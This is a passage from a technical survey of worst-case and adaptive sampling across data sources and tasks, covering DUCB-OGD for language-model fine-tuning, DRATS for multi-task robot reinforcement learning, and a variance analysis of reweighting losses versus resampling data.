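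In one GRPO run on ARC and Countdown, ARC had the higher reward at first but later fell behind. DUCB moved sampling to ARC soon after the crossover, while an EXP3 sampler kept sampling Countdown more often for some time. EXP3 adds up all past losses with equal weight, so if one source's loss is 0.1 higher than another's for 100 steps and then 0.1 lower, EXP3 needs roughly another 100 steps to bring the weights back to equal.

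### Worst-source and average accuracy

Zang and colleagues tested DUCB-OGD on models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and mixtures of two to four sources. For supervised fine-tuning, they combined mathematics with general instructions and tested on GSM8K and IFEval. For DPO, they combined code, multilingual and science preferences. They used two mixtures for GRPO, one containing ARC, Countdown and Zebra, and the other containing four kinds of commonsense question. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

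| Training and model | Worst source: equal sampling | Worst source: DUCB-OGD | Average: equal sampling | Average: DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-3B | 22.85 | 24.02 | 29.79 | 26.95 |
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15 | 28.52 | 39.36 | 37.89 |
| Supervised, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.07 | 24.22 | 25.98 | 25.29 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.76 | 79.33 | 80.53 | 81.59 |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.79 | 77.42 | 81.06 | 81.88 |
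| GRPO reasoning, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.73 | 16.53 | 23.01 | 22.88 |
| GRPO reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89 | 21.81 | 28.98 | 28.74 |
| GRPO reasoning, Llama-3.2-1B | 10.79 | 15.40 | 21.87 | 25.07 |
| GRPO commonsense, Qwen2.5-3B | 65.38 | 69.77 | 72.27 | 75.39 |
| GRPO commonsense, Llama-3.2-3B | 69.23 | 74.41 | 73.44 | 75.78 |
| GRPO commonsense, Qwen3-8B | 81.40 | 81.40 | 83.50 | 87.20 |
| GRPO commonsense, GLM4-9B | 77.91 | 84.88 | 84.08 | 87.74 |

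DUCB-OGD beat equal sampling on the worst source in 11 of 12 cases and tied in the other. Average accuracy fell in five cases, including all three with supervised fine-tuning. The largest drop was on Qwen2.5-3B, where accuracy rose 1.2 points on the weaker of the two benchmarks and fell from about 36.7% to 29.9% on the stronger one.

The best-supported gain is for DPO on Qwen2.5-3B, measured over three pairs of runs. DUCB-OGD beat equal sampling in every pair, by an average of 2.57 points with a standard deviation of 1.04. It took 21.94 seconds per step, compared with 21.90 for equal sampling, a difference well within the variation between runs.

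Some of the other gains were measured on few test questions. The scores on the commonsense tests suggest that the worst source often had only 86 questions. If so, the 7-point gain on GLM4-9B amounts to six more correct answers.

With DPO, AutoMixAlign's AMA-S had higher worst-source accuracy than DUCB-OGD on Qwen2.5-3B, at 80.25%, and the two methods were almost equal on Llama-3.2-3B. A simpler method, which set fixed weights based on the losses from a short run with equal sampling, beat both on the Llama model. It reached 80.24% on the worst source, compared with 77.42% for DUCB-OGD. On Qwen2.5-3B, it did worse than equal sampling.

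Zang and colleagues compared DUCB-OGD with a full implementation of AutoMixAlign, but with only simplified versions of two other methods. *DynamixSFT* (2026) chooses sources for supervised fine-tuning by looking one step ahead at how much each would improve the model. Zang and colleagues replaced this lookahead with the decreases in loss they had already observed. For Multi-Task GRPO, they kept only a version of its sampling weights and left out the filtering of prompts that give no gradient, which had produced much of that method's gain. The results therefore don't show that DUCB-OGD beats either method in full.

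Comparing DUCB-OGD with EXP3 samplers that used the same raw losses or rewards tests discounting more directly. DUCB-OGD had higher worst-source accuracy in all ten such cases with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, by 0.1 to 5.8 points. The smallest lead was on the reasoning tasks with Qwen2.5-1.5B, where EXP3 reached 21.70% on the worst task and its average accuracy was one point higher than DUCB-OGD's.

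## Task sampling in simulated robot control

Reinforcement learning first adopted worst-case methods to protect against errors in the model of the environment. A Markov decision process describes an environment by giving the probability of each next state after each action. Planners usually estimate these probabilities from data, and a small error can change which policy looks best. A robust Markov decision process replaces each estimate with a set of plausible probabilities, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst of them. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) traces this approach to work by Satia and Lave in 1973.

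Suppose a short route earns a robot 10 points and succeeds 90% of the time, while a longer route always earns 8. The short route has the higher expected reward, 9 against 8. But if its success rate could be as low as 70%, its worst-case expected reward is 7, and the robust choice is the longer route. *Robust Dynamic Programming* (Iyengar, 2005) proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming carry over to this worst case if the set of possible transition probabilities is "rectangular", meaning that an adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) defined these sets with bounds on the KL divergence and showed that the robust calculation takes practically no more computing than the ordinary one.

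*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) applied worst-case training to neural network policies for simulated robots. At each iteration, the algorithm samples 240 versions of a robot with different mass, friction, joint damping and inertia. It runs one episode on each and updates the policy on only the worst 10% of episodes, so the objective is a CVaR over the robot's physical parameters. On a one-legged hopper, policies trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly, while the EPOpt policy did well at all the masses tested. Training on the worst 10% instead of the worst half lowered the mean return from 3,122 to 3,063 but raised the 10th percentile from 1,196 to 2,848. The first 100 of 200 iterations used every episode, because starting with only the worst ones made learning unstable.

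### Target returns as constraints

EPOpt keeps the robot's task fixed and varies only the physics. Corrado and colleagues take the worst case over separate tasks, such as opening a window and inserting a peg. Their method, Distributionally Robust Adaptive Task Sampling (DRATS), trains one policy that receives the task's identity as an input. Standard multi-task training collects the same amount of data on every task, which gives easy tasks more than they need and hard tasks too little.

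DRATS starts from a set of constraints. Each task $i$ has a target return $J_i^{\text{ref}}$, and the goal is a policy whose return $J_i(\theta)$ reaches the target on every task. The method minimizes the largest return gap:

$$g_i(\theta) = \max\{J_i^{\text{ref}} - J_i(\theta),\,0\} \qquad\qquad \min_\theta \max_i\, g_i(\theta)$$

If no policy can meet all the targets, this objective spreads the shortfall as evenly as possible. The task probabilities follow the KL-penalized exponentiated-gradient update from the first section. Training repeats six steps:

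1. Draw tasks from the current distribution $q$ and run an episode on each, until the batch is full.
2. Average the returns of each task's episodes.
3. Update the target returns, if the method is estimating them.
4. Divide each gap by $J_i^{\text{ref}} - J_i^{\text{rand}}$, where $J_i^{\text{rand}}$ is a random policy's return, so that all gaps lie between 0 and 1.
5. Update $q$ with these gaps, then raise any probability that is below a set minimum.
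6. Update the policy on the batch with an on-policy method, usually PPO.

The next example shows one update for three tasks. It uses the ten-task benchmark's inverse temperature of $\eta = 8$ and step size of $\alpha = 4$, and assumes that a random policy earns no reward. With these settings, each new probability is proportional to $\sqrt{q_i}\,\exp(4g_i)$.

| Task | Target | Current return | Gap | Old probability | After the update | After the minimum |
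|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open window | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.034 | 0.083 |
| Push | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.192 | 0.182 |
| Insert peg | 5,000 | 500 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.775 | 0.735 |

In a batch of 200, peg insertion would go from about 40 episodes to 147. Each task's minimum sampling probability is $1/(4k)$ for $k$ tasks, or 0.083 here, so a quarter of the data is always split equally among the tasks.

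The minimum also keeps the gap estimates usable. If a batch has no episodes from a solved task, the algorithm records its return as zero, which makes the gap look large. In a small Gridworld test, where an agent walks to a goal cell, this error made large step sizes harmful, and learning was fastest with the smallest step size tested. Results were nearly the same for inverse temperatures from 2 to 16.

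### Estimating the targets during training

Ideally, the target would be the highest return a policy can reach on the task, but this is rarely known. DRATS can instead use the highest return observed so far. But if a robot is stuck at a low return, the target stays low too, and the task may look solved.

For tasks with a clear definition of success, Corrado and colleagues avoid this by starting with an upper bound on the return, the maximum reward per step times the maximum episode length, which is 5,000 on their robot-arm tasks. Once the success rate passes 50%, they replace the bound with the highest observed return.

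The walking and swimming robot tasks have no such definition of success, so their targets are always observed returns. Even so, DRATS gave a lot of data to a task on which the other methods made no progress. The scaling in step 4 may explain this. If a random policy earns 0, the best observed return is 60 and the current average is 15, the scaled gap is 0.75, even if a good policy could earn thousands. A large gap can therefore reflect random variation in the returns of an untrained policy.

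### What the convergence theorem assumes

After $T$ rounds with a suitable step size, the theorem gives

$$\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_i(\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_\theta\max_i g_i(\theta) + \frac{\log k}{\eta} + \frac{G\sqrt{2\log k}+C}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $G$ bounds the gradient in the weight update and $C$ comes from an assumption about the policy. The last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The middle term is the cost of the KL penalty, and only a higher inverse temperature reduces it. To bring the total error below $\epsilon$, Corrado and colleagues set $\eta = 2\log k/\epsilon$. With ten tasks and an error of 0.1, this gives an inverse temperature of about 46.

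The experiments use much lower values. At the settings for 6, 10 and 50 tasks, the middle term is 0.45, 0.29 and 1.30, respectively. Scaled gaps never exceed 1, so the bound for 50 tasks holds trivially. The left side is also an average over the whole run, so the final policy could do badly on a task even if this average were small. Dynamic regret measures this problem.

The assumption about the policy is that it has low regret:

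$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i q_{t,i}\,g_i(\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i q_{t,i}\,g_i(\theta) + C\sqrt{T}$$

This must hold for every sequence of task distributions. Corrado and colleagues say that online gradient descent meets this requirement and that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, is equivalent to online gradient descent in this setting. But the standard regret guarantee for gradient descent requires convex losses, and the return gap of a neural network policy is not convex in its parameters. Most of the experiments also use PPO instead of REINFORCE.

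A policy that gets stuck violates the assumption. Suppose some policy has a gap of 0.1 on every task, but the policy being trained stays at a gap of 0.9 on a task that gets half the samples and reaches 0.1 on the rest. Regret then grows by 0.4 per round. From round 100 to round 10,000, regret grows a hundredfold, while $C\sqrt{T}$ grows only tenfold. This can happen in practice, since several methods in the experiments made no progress on one robot.

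### Results on three benchmarks

MuJoCo6 consists of six simulated bodies that learn to move: Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. MT10 and MT50, from the MetaWorld benchmark, contain 10 and 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The table lists the tasks on which the methods differed most.

| Benchmark | Training runs per method | Tasks that drive the differences |
|---|---|---|
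| MuJoCo6 | 20 | Ant, Humanoid |
| MT10 | 20 | Pick and place, push, peg insertion |
| MT50 | 10 | Hard tasks such as disassembly and pick and place with a wall |

DRATS had the highest average return on all three benchmarks, mostly because it did better on the worst tasks. The results appear as plots, so the size of the lead is hard to state exactly.

Only DRATS solved both Ant and Humanoid. It gave Ant 40% to 70% of the samples for the first 50 million time steps. Corrado and colleagues report that all the other methods gave Ant about 30% for most of training and made no progress on it. The 30% figure can't apply to equal sampling, which gives each of the six tasks 17%. Ant's larger share gave it both more data and more influence on each policy update, so this result alone doesn't show which mattered.

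On the three hard MT10 tasks, DRATS took 6 million time steps, or 60 policy updates, to exceed the final return of equal sampling. On MT50, it gave hard tasks two to three times the probability that other methods did. It also outperformed equal sampling on MT10 when combined with either of two specialized multi-task networks, MOORE and Soft Modularization, with ten runs for each network. Five runs with MOORE on MT50 gave similar results.

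### Why the other sampling rules fell behind

The main experiments included equal sampling and three adaptive rules. The table shows how each adaptive rule treats a hard task on which the policy has not yet improved.

| Rule | Tasks it favours | Hard task with no progress yet |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | Largest recent change in return | Low probability, because the return barely changes |
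| Learning potential | Largest errors in the critic's predictions | Low probability if the critic predicts the failures correctly |
| Hard first | A few unsolved tasks with the lowest returns | High probability until the rule sets the task aside |
| DRATS | Largest return gap | High probability if the target is well above the current return |

Sampling by learning progress was slower than equal sampling on Humanoid because the return rose too gradually for the method to sample the task often. On MT10, sampling by learning progress or learning potential first favoured easy tasks, such as opening and closing a window, and moved to the harder ones much later. On MT50, neither method did better than equal sampling. Learning progress also cut its sampling of easy tasks too early, as their learning curves flattened. Its return on one button-pressing task ended near 3,500, against 3,700 for the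 other methods.

Multi-Task GRPO instead samples a task more when performance on it improves slowly. *T3S* (2026) uses a similar rule for robot-arm tasks, raising a task's sampling probability when its performance is low or its learning is slow.

Hard first is an adaptation of SMT, a scheduler that Cho and colleagues published in 2024. It samples equally from the $K$ unsolved tasks with the lowest returns, with $K = 3$ on MT10. When a task's return passes an upper threshold, the scheduler counts it as solved and replaces it with the next unsolved one. If a task does not pass a lower threshold within a fixed number of steps, the scheduler sets it aside until the last part of training. On MT10 and MT50, performance on hard tasks repeatedly collapsed after the scheduler counted them as solved and switched to sampling other tasks, and the policy had to relearn them.

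This collapse partly reflects the test conditions. SMT was designed for off-policy learning, where a replay buffer keeps old episodes from solved tasks and helps prevent forgetting, but PPO discards old episodes. Corrado and colleagues let solved tasks return to the active set if their returns fell. They also removed SMT's periodic network resets, because without a buffer PPO would have had to relearn from scratch after each one. To give SMT the best chance, they chose its thresholds from DRATS's own learning curves. The comparison therefore shows that abrupt switching works badly with PPO, but it doesn't test SMT as published.

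Hard first may have had another disadvantage on MuJoCo6. Swimmer counted as solved at a return of 90 and Humanoid at 5,000, so a rule that ranks tasks by raw return would usually pick Swimmer first. DRATS avoids this by scaling the gaps.

The other two rules also differed from their published forms in the experiments. Learning progress came from a method for continuous ranges of tasks, and learning potential from one that ranked its scores before turning them into probabilities. Here, both used DRATS's weight update with their own scores in place of the return gap. This isolates the effect of the score, but a score may work better with the update designed for it. All methods used the same PPO settings and minimum probability, and scaled each task's advantages separately.

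Tuning was done only on MuJoCo6, with three candidate temperatures each for DRATS and these two rules. A search on MT10 and MT50 would have taken too much compute, so each method ran there with a single setting. The paper's text and tables give different temperatures for the two rules, which makes it harder to judge how well those rules were tuned.

Corrado and colleagues compared methods on four Gridworld tasks with increasingly distant goals, running each method 50 times. Curriculum methods often start with easy tasks so that what the policy learns can transfer to hard ones. DRATS learned fastest when one network handled all four tasks. It also learned fastest when each task had its own network, which prevented transfer between tasks.

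### Targets that no policy can reach

DRATS cannot detect a task that cannot be learned. Suppose one MT10 task stays at a gap of 1 while the policy solves the other nine. The softmax would give that task 99.7% of the probability, and the minimums for the other tasks would reduce this to 77.5%. The task would keep that share of the data for the rest of training. On MT50, where the inverse temperature is lower, at 3, one such task would get 29%. SMT limits this waste by setting the task aside, but it may also set aside a task that only needed more time.

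A target can also be too high for a task that the policy is learning well. At a return of 2,400, the gap from the initial target of 5,000 is 0.52. If the success rate then passes 50% and the target becomes the best observed return of 3,700, the gap drops to 0.35 without any change in the policy. At an inverse temperature of 8, the task's softmax weight falls from 64 times that of a solved task to about 17 times.

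Two tasks can require opposite actions without conflict, because the policy knows which task it faces, but they still compete for the capacity of one network. Suppose the network can represent either a policy with gaps of 0 and 0.6 on two tasks or one with gaps of 0.4 on both. DRATS prefers the second policy, even though its average gap is higher (0.4 against 0.3). Corrado and colleagues suggest that users with other preferences set lower targets for some tasks. If the second task's target is low enough for the first policy to meet it, that policy becomes optimal.

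DRATS affects which task's gradient dominates when gradients conflict, because a task with 70% of the episodes contributes far more to the combined update than one with 3%. Corrado and colleagues say that DRATS leaves the expected gradient unchanged, unlike methods that alter conflicting gradients, but this is true only of each task's own gradient.

### Sampling by distance from a target in 2017

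Sharma, Hegde and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling*, used almost the same signal to train one network on several Atari video games. For a game with target score $J_i^{\text{ref}}$ and average recent score $J_i$, their simplest method, A5C, samples it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(m_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(m_j/\tau)}, \qquad m_i = \frac{J_i^{\text{ref}} - J_i}{J_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

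where $\tau$ is a temperature. These are DRATS's softmax weights with $\eta = 1/\tau$, if a random policy scores zero and no game exceeds its target. The targets came from published results, so the method didn't require training a specialist for each game.

A second method treats the choice of game as a bandit problem and uses a discounted upper-confidence-bound rule, as DUCB-OGD does for language models. A third trains another network to choose the next game and rewards that network partly for the agent's performance on its three worst games. The table shows results for four of the seven sets of games. Each result is the average share of the target score reached, with the share for each game capped at 1.

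| Games in the set | Equal sampling | A5C | Bandit | Learned sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (used for tuning) | 0.316 | 0.799 | 0.779 | 0.779 |
| 8 | 0.295 | 0.915 | 0.938 | 0.963 |
| 12 | 0.286 | 0.741 | 0.756 | 0.730 |
| 21 | 0.308 | 0.607 | 0.375 | 0.648 |

Sharma and colleagues say their methods more than doubled the score of equal sampling. The methods did so on most sets of games, but the bandit gained only 22% on the set of 21 games, and the gains on one set of six games were 27% to 51%.

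A5C moves straight to the softmax weights and has no minimum probability or convergence theorem. DRATS adds gradual updates, a minimum probability and targets estimated during training. Corrado and colleagues do not cite A5C or compare DRATS with it, so their benchmarks do not show how much these additions contribute. The closest evidence is the Gridworld test of step sizes, where moving straight to the softmax weights was slower than moving gradually.

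### Whether DRATS came first

Corrado and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, only Mandal and colleagues and Panaganti and colleagues had previously studied DRO for reinforcement learning, both in RLHF for language models. However, Panaganti and colleagues don't use RLHF in the usual sense, because they train on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

The claim is wrong about reinforcement learning in general. Robust Markov decision processes already minimized over sets of probability distributions, and the term "distributionally robust" is old too. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) cites a paper called *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and the introductory text *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites another on the foundations of distributionally robust reinforcement learning. Within RLHF, Zheng and colleagues had combined group DRO with PPO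 in 2023, and MaxMin-RLHF followed in 2024.

The paper also claims, more narrowly, that DRATS is the first application of DRO to multi-task reinforcement learning in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as joint torques. The most serious challenge to this claim is EPOpt, which optimized a CVaR for simulated robots ten years earlier. But its robots differed only in their physics, and the policy had no input identifying which version it was controlling. If "multi-task" means separate tasks that the policy can distinguish, EPOpt does not qualify. A5C handles separate tasks, but they are video games with 18 discrete actions, and Sharma and colleagues present it as active learning instead of deriving it from a worst-case objective. The narrower claim may therefore be correct, although the sampling rule was not new.

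## Weighting a task's loss compared with collecting more of its data

DRATS collects more episodes from hard tasks, whereas most DRO methods multiply those tasks' losses by larger weights. Both approaches have the same gradient on average, so any difference in learning must come from the noise around that average and how the optimizer responds to it. In reinforcement learning, that noise includes whether the batch contains any successful episodes.

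### The same gradient on average

Suppose a batch has $n$ episodes from $k$ tasks with weights $q_i$ that sum to one. Let $g_{ij}$ be the gradient computed from episode $j$ of task $i$, whose expected value is $\nabla L_i$. Objective reweighting collects $n/k$ episodes from each task, while adaptive sampling collects $nq_i$ episodes from task $i$:

$$\hat g_{\text{weight}} = \sum_i q_i\,\frac{k}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n/k} g_{ij} \qquad\qquad \hat g_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{nq_i} g_{ij}$$

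If we weight the losses, task $i$'s average gradient has expected value $\nabla L_i$, and multiplying it by the weight gives $q_i\nabla L_i$. If we instead collect data in proportion to the weights, task $i$ contributes $nq_i$ gradients, each with expected value $\nabla L_i$, and dividing their sum by $n$ also gives an expected value of $q_i\nabla L_i$. Summed over tasks, both estimates therefore have expected value $\sum_i q_i\nabla L_i$.

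This holds for one update of a given policy, with weights set before the batch is collected. After that update, the two learners have different policies and usually different weights, so even their expected gradients can differ.

### How much noise each method adds

Let $s_i$ be the variance of the gradient from one episode of task $i$, summed over the parameters. If the episodes are independent, an average over $m$ of them has variance $s_i/m$, and multiplying that average by $q_i$ multiplies its variance by $q_i^2$. With equal collection, $m = n/k$, so the total variance is

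$$\text{Var}_{\text{weight}} = \sum_i q_i^2\,\frac{s_i}{n/k} = \frac{k}{n}\sum_i q_i^2 s_i$$

With sampling, the batch average contains $nq_i$ terms from task $i$, each divided by $n$:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i nq_i s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i s_i$$

Suppose four tasks have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and each has a per-episode gradient variance of 1. With 100 episodes, collecting 25 per task and reweighting the losses gives a gradient estimate with variance $0.04 \times 0.52 = 0.0208$, while sampling tasks in proportion to their weights gives 0.01. The reweighted batch is as noisy as a batch of 48 episodes sampled in proportion to the weights. If one task has all the weight, only 25 of the 100 reweighted episodes affect the gradient.

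Sampling is never noisier than reweighting when the variances are equal, because $k\sum_i q_i^2$ is at least 1. But it can be noisier when they differ. If the first three tasks have a variance of 10 and the fourth has 0.1, reweighting gives a gradient variance of about 0.0140 and sampling about 0.0307. Sampling uses 70 episodes on a gradient that a few episodes could measure well, and only 10 on each noisy task. If the first three tasks have equal variances, sampling is less noisy as long as the fourth task's variance is more than a seventh of theirs.

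The best allocation takes both the weights and the variances into account. If task $i$ gets $n_i$ episodes and its average gradient gets the weight $q_i$, the variance is $\sum_i q_i^2 s_i/n_i$. Minimizing this for a fixed total, with a multiplier $\lambda$, gives

$$-\frac{q_i^2 s_i}{n_i^2} + \lambda = 0 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n_i \propto q_i\sqrt{s_i}$$

The number of episodes should therefore be proportional to the weight times the standard deviation. The table compares this allocation with the other two.

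| Collection | Variance if all $s_i = 1$ | Variance if $s = (10, 10, 10, 0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, with weighted losses | 0.0208 | 0.0140 |
| In proportion to $q$ | 0.0100 | 0.0307 |
| In proportion to $q_i\sqrt{s_i}$ | 0.0100 | 0.0137 |

With equal variances, the best allocation matches sampling from $q$. In the uneven case, the best allocation gives each noisy task 27 episodes and the fourth task 19, which is so close to an equal split that reweighting does almost as well.

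These formulas assume fixed task counts, but DRATS and AMA-S draw tasks at random, which makes the batch's composition another source of noise. If each episode comes from task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and has weight $q_i/p_i$, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_i \frac{q_i^2}{p_i}\left(s_i + \|\nabla L_i\|^2\right) - \Big\|\sum_i q_i\nabla L_i\Big\|^2\right]$$

Suppose all four tasks have a variance of 1 and the same expected gradient, of length 1. Sampling from $q$ still gives 0.01, because it doesn't matter which task an episode comes from. Drawing tasks with equal probability and weighting them gives 0.0316 instead of 0.0208, because the total weight in the batch now varies too.

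### A weight cannot create a first success

On a task with a sparse reward, most early episodes fail and provide almost no learning signal. Suppose the fourth task in the example has a success rate of 1%. Equal collection gives it 25 episodes per batch, so the probability of at least one success in a batch is $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22%. Sampling from $q$ gives it 70 episodes and raises the probability to 51%. If the policy didn't change, the chance of finding no success in ten batches would be 8% with equal collection and less than 0.1% with sampling from $q$.

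The expected gradients still match, because each success counts 2.8 times as much under reweighting. But the reweighted learner usually learns nothing from the task and occasionally takes a large step based on a single episode, which may include many actions that didn't contribute to its success. Finding a success early can also raise the success rate, so the next batch is likely to contain more successes.

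Variance alone can understate how much data such a task needs. Suppose every success produces the same gradient and every failure produces a zero gradient. At a success rate of $p$, the variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a task with a 1% success rate has a standard deviation of about 0.10, compared with 0.50 for a task at 50%. If the other three tasks are at 50%, the best allocation in the previous section gives the hard task only 32 of the 100 episodes, even though it has 70% of the weight. This allocation minimizes the noise in the combined gradient but leaves a poor estimate of the hard task's own gradient.

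Relative to its length, the gradient estimate from $m$ episodes has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,m}}$$

At a 50% success rate, 25 episodes give an estimate with a relative error of 20%. At a 1% success rate, the error is 199% with 25 episodes and 119% with 70, and reaching 20% takes 2,475 episodes. Going from 25 to 70 episodes therefore improves the estimate but doesn't make it accurate. If the policy can never succeed, neither weighting the task's loss nor collecting more of its data helps until something else, such as better exploration or an intermediate reward, makes success possible.

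### Why large weights can destabilize training

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show how the extra noise can change where training ends. Their first example has one parameter $\theta$ and two groups. The first group's loss is lowest at $\theta = -1$ and flat for positive $\theta$, while the second group's is lowest at $\theta = 1$ and flat for negative $\theta$. The groups should count for 40% and 60%, so $\theta = 1$ is the better solution. But they make up 90% and 10% of the data, so reweighting multiplies the second group's gradient by $0.6/0.1 = 6$.

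With a learning rate of 0.5, each weighted example from the second group moves $\theta$ toward 1 by three times the distance between them, so $\theta$ lands on the other side of 1, twice as far away. Starting at 1.1, five such examples take $\theta$ to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. At that point only the first group's loss has a slope, and $\theta$ settles near −1. Resampling instead draws the second group 60% of the time at normal weight, and each draw halves the distance from $\theta$ to 1.

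An and colleagues call a minimum stable if the expected squared distance from it does not grow. Near $\theta = 1$, each step multiplies this quantity by 1.30 with reweighting and by 0.55 with resampling. Their conditions imply that reweighting is stable there only for learning rates up to 1/3, while resampling is stable for rates up to 2.

A smaller learning rate doesn't remove the problem entirely. In a second example, with V-shaped losses and a learning rate of 0.12, the parameter still moved from the better minimum to the worse one under reweighting, but stayed at the better one under resampling. With the same group proportions, the variance of the reweighted gradient is about 3.24 near the better minimum and 0.018 near the worse one, so random steps push the parameter out of the better minimum much more easily than out of the worse one. With resampling, the variance is 0.24 near both.

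These examples are extreme because each step uses one randomly chosen data point and the groups barely affect each other's regions. All members of a group also have the same loss, so the noise comes entirely from which group is sampled. A batch with exactly nine data points from the first group and one from the second would have no noise under reweighting. The paper's result for several parameters is also limited, because it assumes that the noise is constant within each region.

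They then compared the methods on real data, averaging ten runs of a three-layer network for each. One task was to predict which of a bank's clients would open a term deposit, which 4,640 did and 36,548 did not. The other was to predict house prices, using 11,767 cheap homes and 1,726 expensive ones. Both corrections aimed to give the two groups in each dataset equal influence.

| Method | Bank clients: ranking score | House prices: mean squared error |
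|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.928 | 103,860 |
| Reweighting | 0.931 | 90,436 to 93,567 |
| Resampling | 0.952 | 79,679 |

The ranking score is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that the model ranks a random client who opened a deposit above a random client who did not. The range for house prices covers three settings of the weights. Resampling was better on both tasks, but the bank experiment used the optimizer's default settings for every method. According to the theory, reweighting needs a lower learning rate, so tuning the learning rate separately for each method might have narrowed the gap.

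A third test, from reinforcement learning, involved estimating the expected discounted reward of a policy that steps left or right with equal probability around a ring of 32 positions, using data from a policy that favours one direction. If that second policy takes one action 90% of the time and the other 10%, reweighting multiplies updates from the common action by 0.56 and updates from the rare one by 5. Resampling picks stored steps from the same position so that both actions are equally common. As the difference between the two policies grew, the reweighted estimates got worse, while the resampled ones stayed close to the correct values.

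### Adaptive optimizers and clipping

Adam, the optimizer in the bank and housing experiments, divides each parameter's update by the root mean square of its recent gradients. This cancels the overall scale of the loss, so multiplying all the loss weights by ten has almost no effect. The extra noise still shrinks the steps because it raises the root mean square.

For a single parameter with an expected gradient of 0.1, the equal-variance figures above give a root mean square gradient of $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.0208} = 0.175$ for reweighting and $\sqrt{0.01+0.01} = 0.141$ for sampling. The average step is then proportional to 0.57 for reweighting and 0.71 for sampling, so reweighting's average step is about 19% smaller even though the expected gradients are equal.

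Clipping the gradient's length has a larger effect when successes are rare. In the example with a 1% success rate, suppose that every success produces the same gradient, of length 100, and that other episodes produce none. After averaging and weighting, one success adds 2.8 to the gradient under reweighting and 1 under sampling. The expected total is 0.7 in both cases. If the optimizer clips the gradient's length to 1, any batch with at least one success contributes exactly 1. The expected contribution then falls from 0.7 to 0.22 with reweighting and 0.51 with sampling, the probabilities that a batch contains a success.

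PPO also clips each action separately. When an action has a positive advantage, its gradient becomes zero once the action's probability has risen by a set amount (20% in the DRATS experiments). A larger weight makes the policy reach this limit sooner but does not raise the limit. More episodes provide more actions to learn from, each with its own limit.

Normalizing advantages can cancel the task weights. PPO implementations often divide the advantages by their standard deviation, and DRATS does this separately for each task. Multiplying a task's returns by 0.7 before this step also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.7, so the weight has no effect. It has to be applied after normalization instead.

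### Applying the weights twice

A learner that samples tasks from $q$ must not also multiply their losses by $q$, because the expected gradient would then be $\sum_i q_i^2\nabla L_i$. Squared and rescaled to sum to 1, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 become about 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.94, so the three easier tasks get 6% of the total weight instead of 30%. If the weights are a softmax of the return gaps, squaring and rescaling them is equivalent to doubling the inverse temperature.

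The opposite mistake is to average the losses within each task and then average over tasks. The hard task then has the same influence as every other task, even if the batch contains 70 of its episodes. The extra episodes still make the estimate of its gradient more accurate, but the objective is again the ordinary average over tasks.

The correct weight for an episode is $q_i/p_i$, where $q_i$ is its task's weight and $p_i$ is the task's actual share of the batch. This ratio is 1 when the shares match the task weights, and $kq_i$ when all $k$ tasks have equal shares. It also corrects a batch that the learner started collecting before it last changed the task weights.

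### Repeated examples and new episodes

Resampling a fixed dataset adds no new information. To balance the bank's clients, An and colleagues drew each client who had opened a deposit about eight times as often as each client who had not. This makes the optimizer's steps steadier, but the learner still has only 4,640 examples of clients who opened a deposit.

In reinforcement learning, every draw produces a new episode. Seventy episodes of a task can visit states that 25 would have missed, and they give the critic more experience with the task. When a network fits all its training data, the effect of loss weights fades. Collecting new episodes partly avoids this problem because the learner is no longer fitting a fixed set of examples.

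Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao's *On-Demand Sampling* (2022) concerns a learner that can choose which of several distributions each new example comes from. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) cites it among earlier work on multi-distribution learning, where a learner must perform well on every distribution. This choice can save data when some distributions need more examples than others. If nine tasks each need 100 examples and a tenth needs 1,000, collecting equally from all ten takes 10,000 examples, while collecting only what each task needs takes 1,900.

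But the learner has to find out which task is hard, and it can favour that task only once its results begin to differ from those of the others. A proof in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) hides one learning problem at a random position among $k$ that look alike. An algorithm that draws at most $M$ examples in total then draws, on average, at most $M/k$ of them from the hidden problem. With 50 tasks and 100,000 examples, that is at most 2,000.

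### Outdated estimates for neglected tasks

Collecting less data on a task also makes its performance harder to measure. On the ten-task robot benchmark, DRATS samples each task with a probability of at least 2.5%, so a task at that minimum gets an average of five episodes in a batch of 200. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time, a success rate estimated from five episodes has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Sampling all tasks equally would give 20 episodes per task and a standard error of 9 points. A sampler may therefore take longer to detect that performance on a rarely sampled task is falling.

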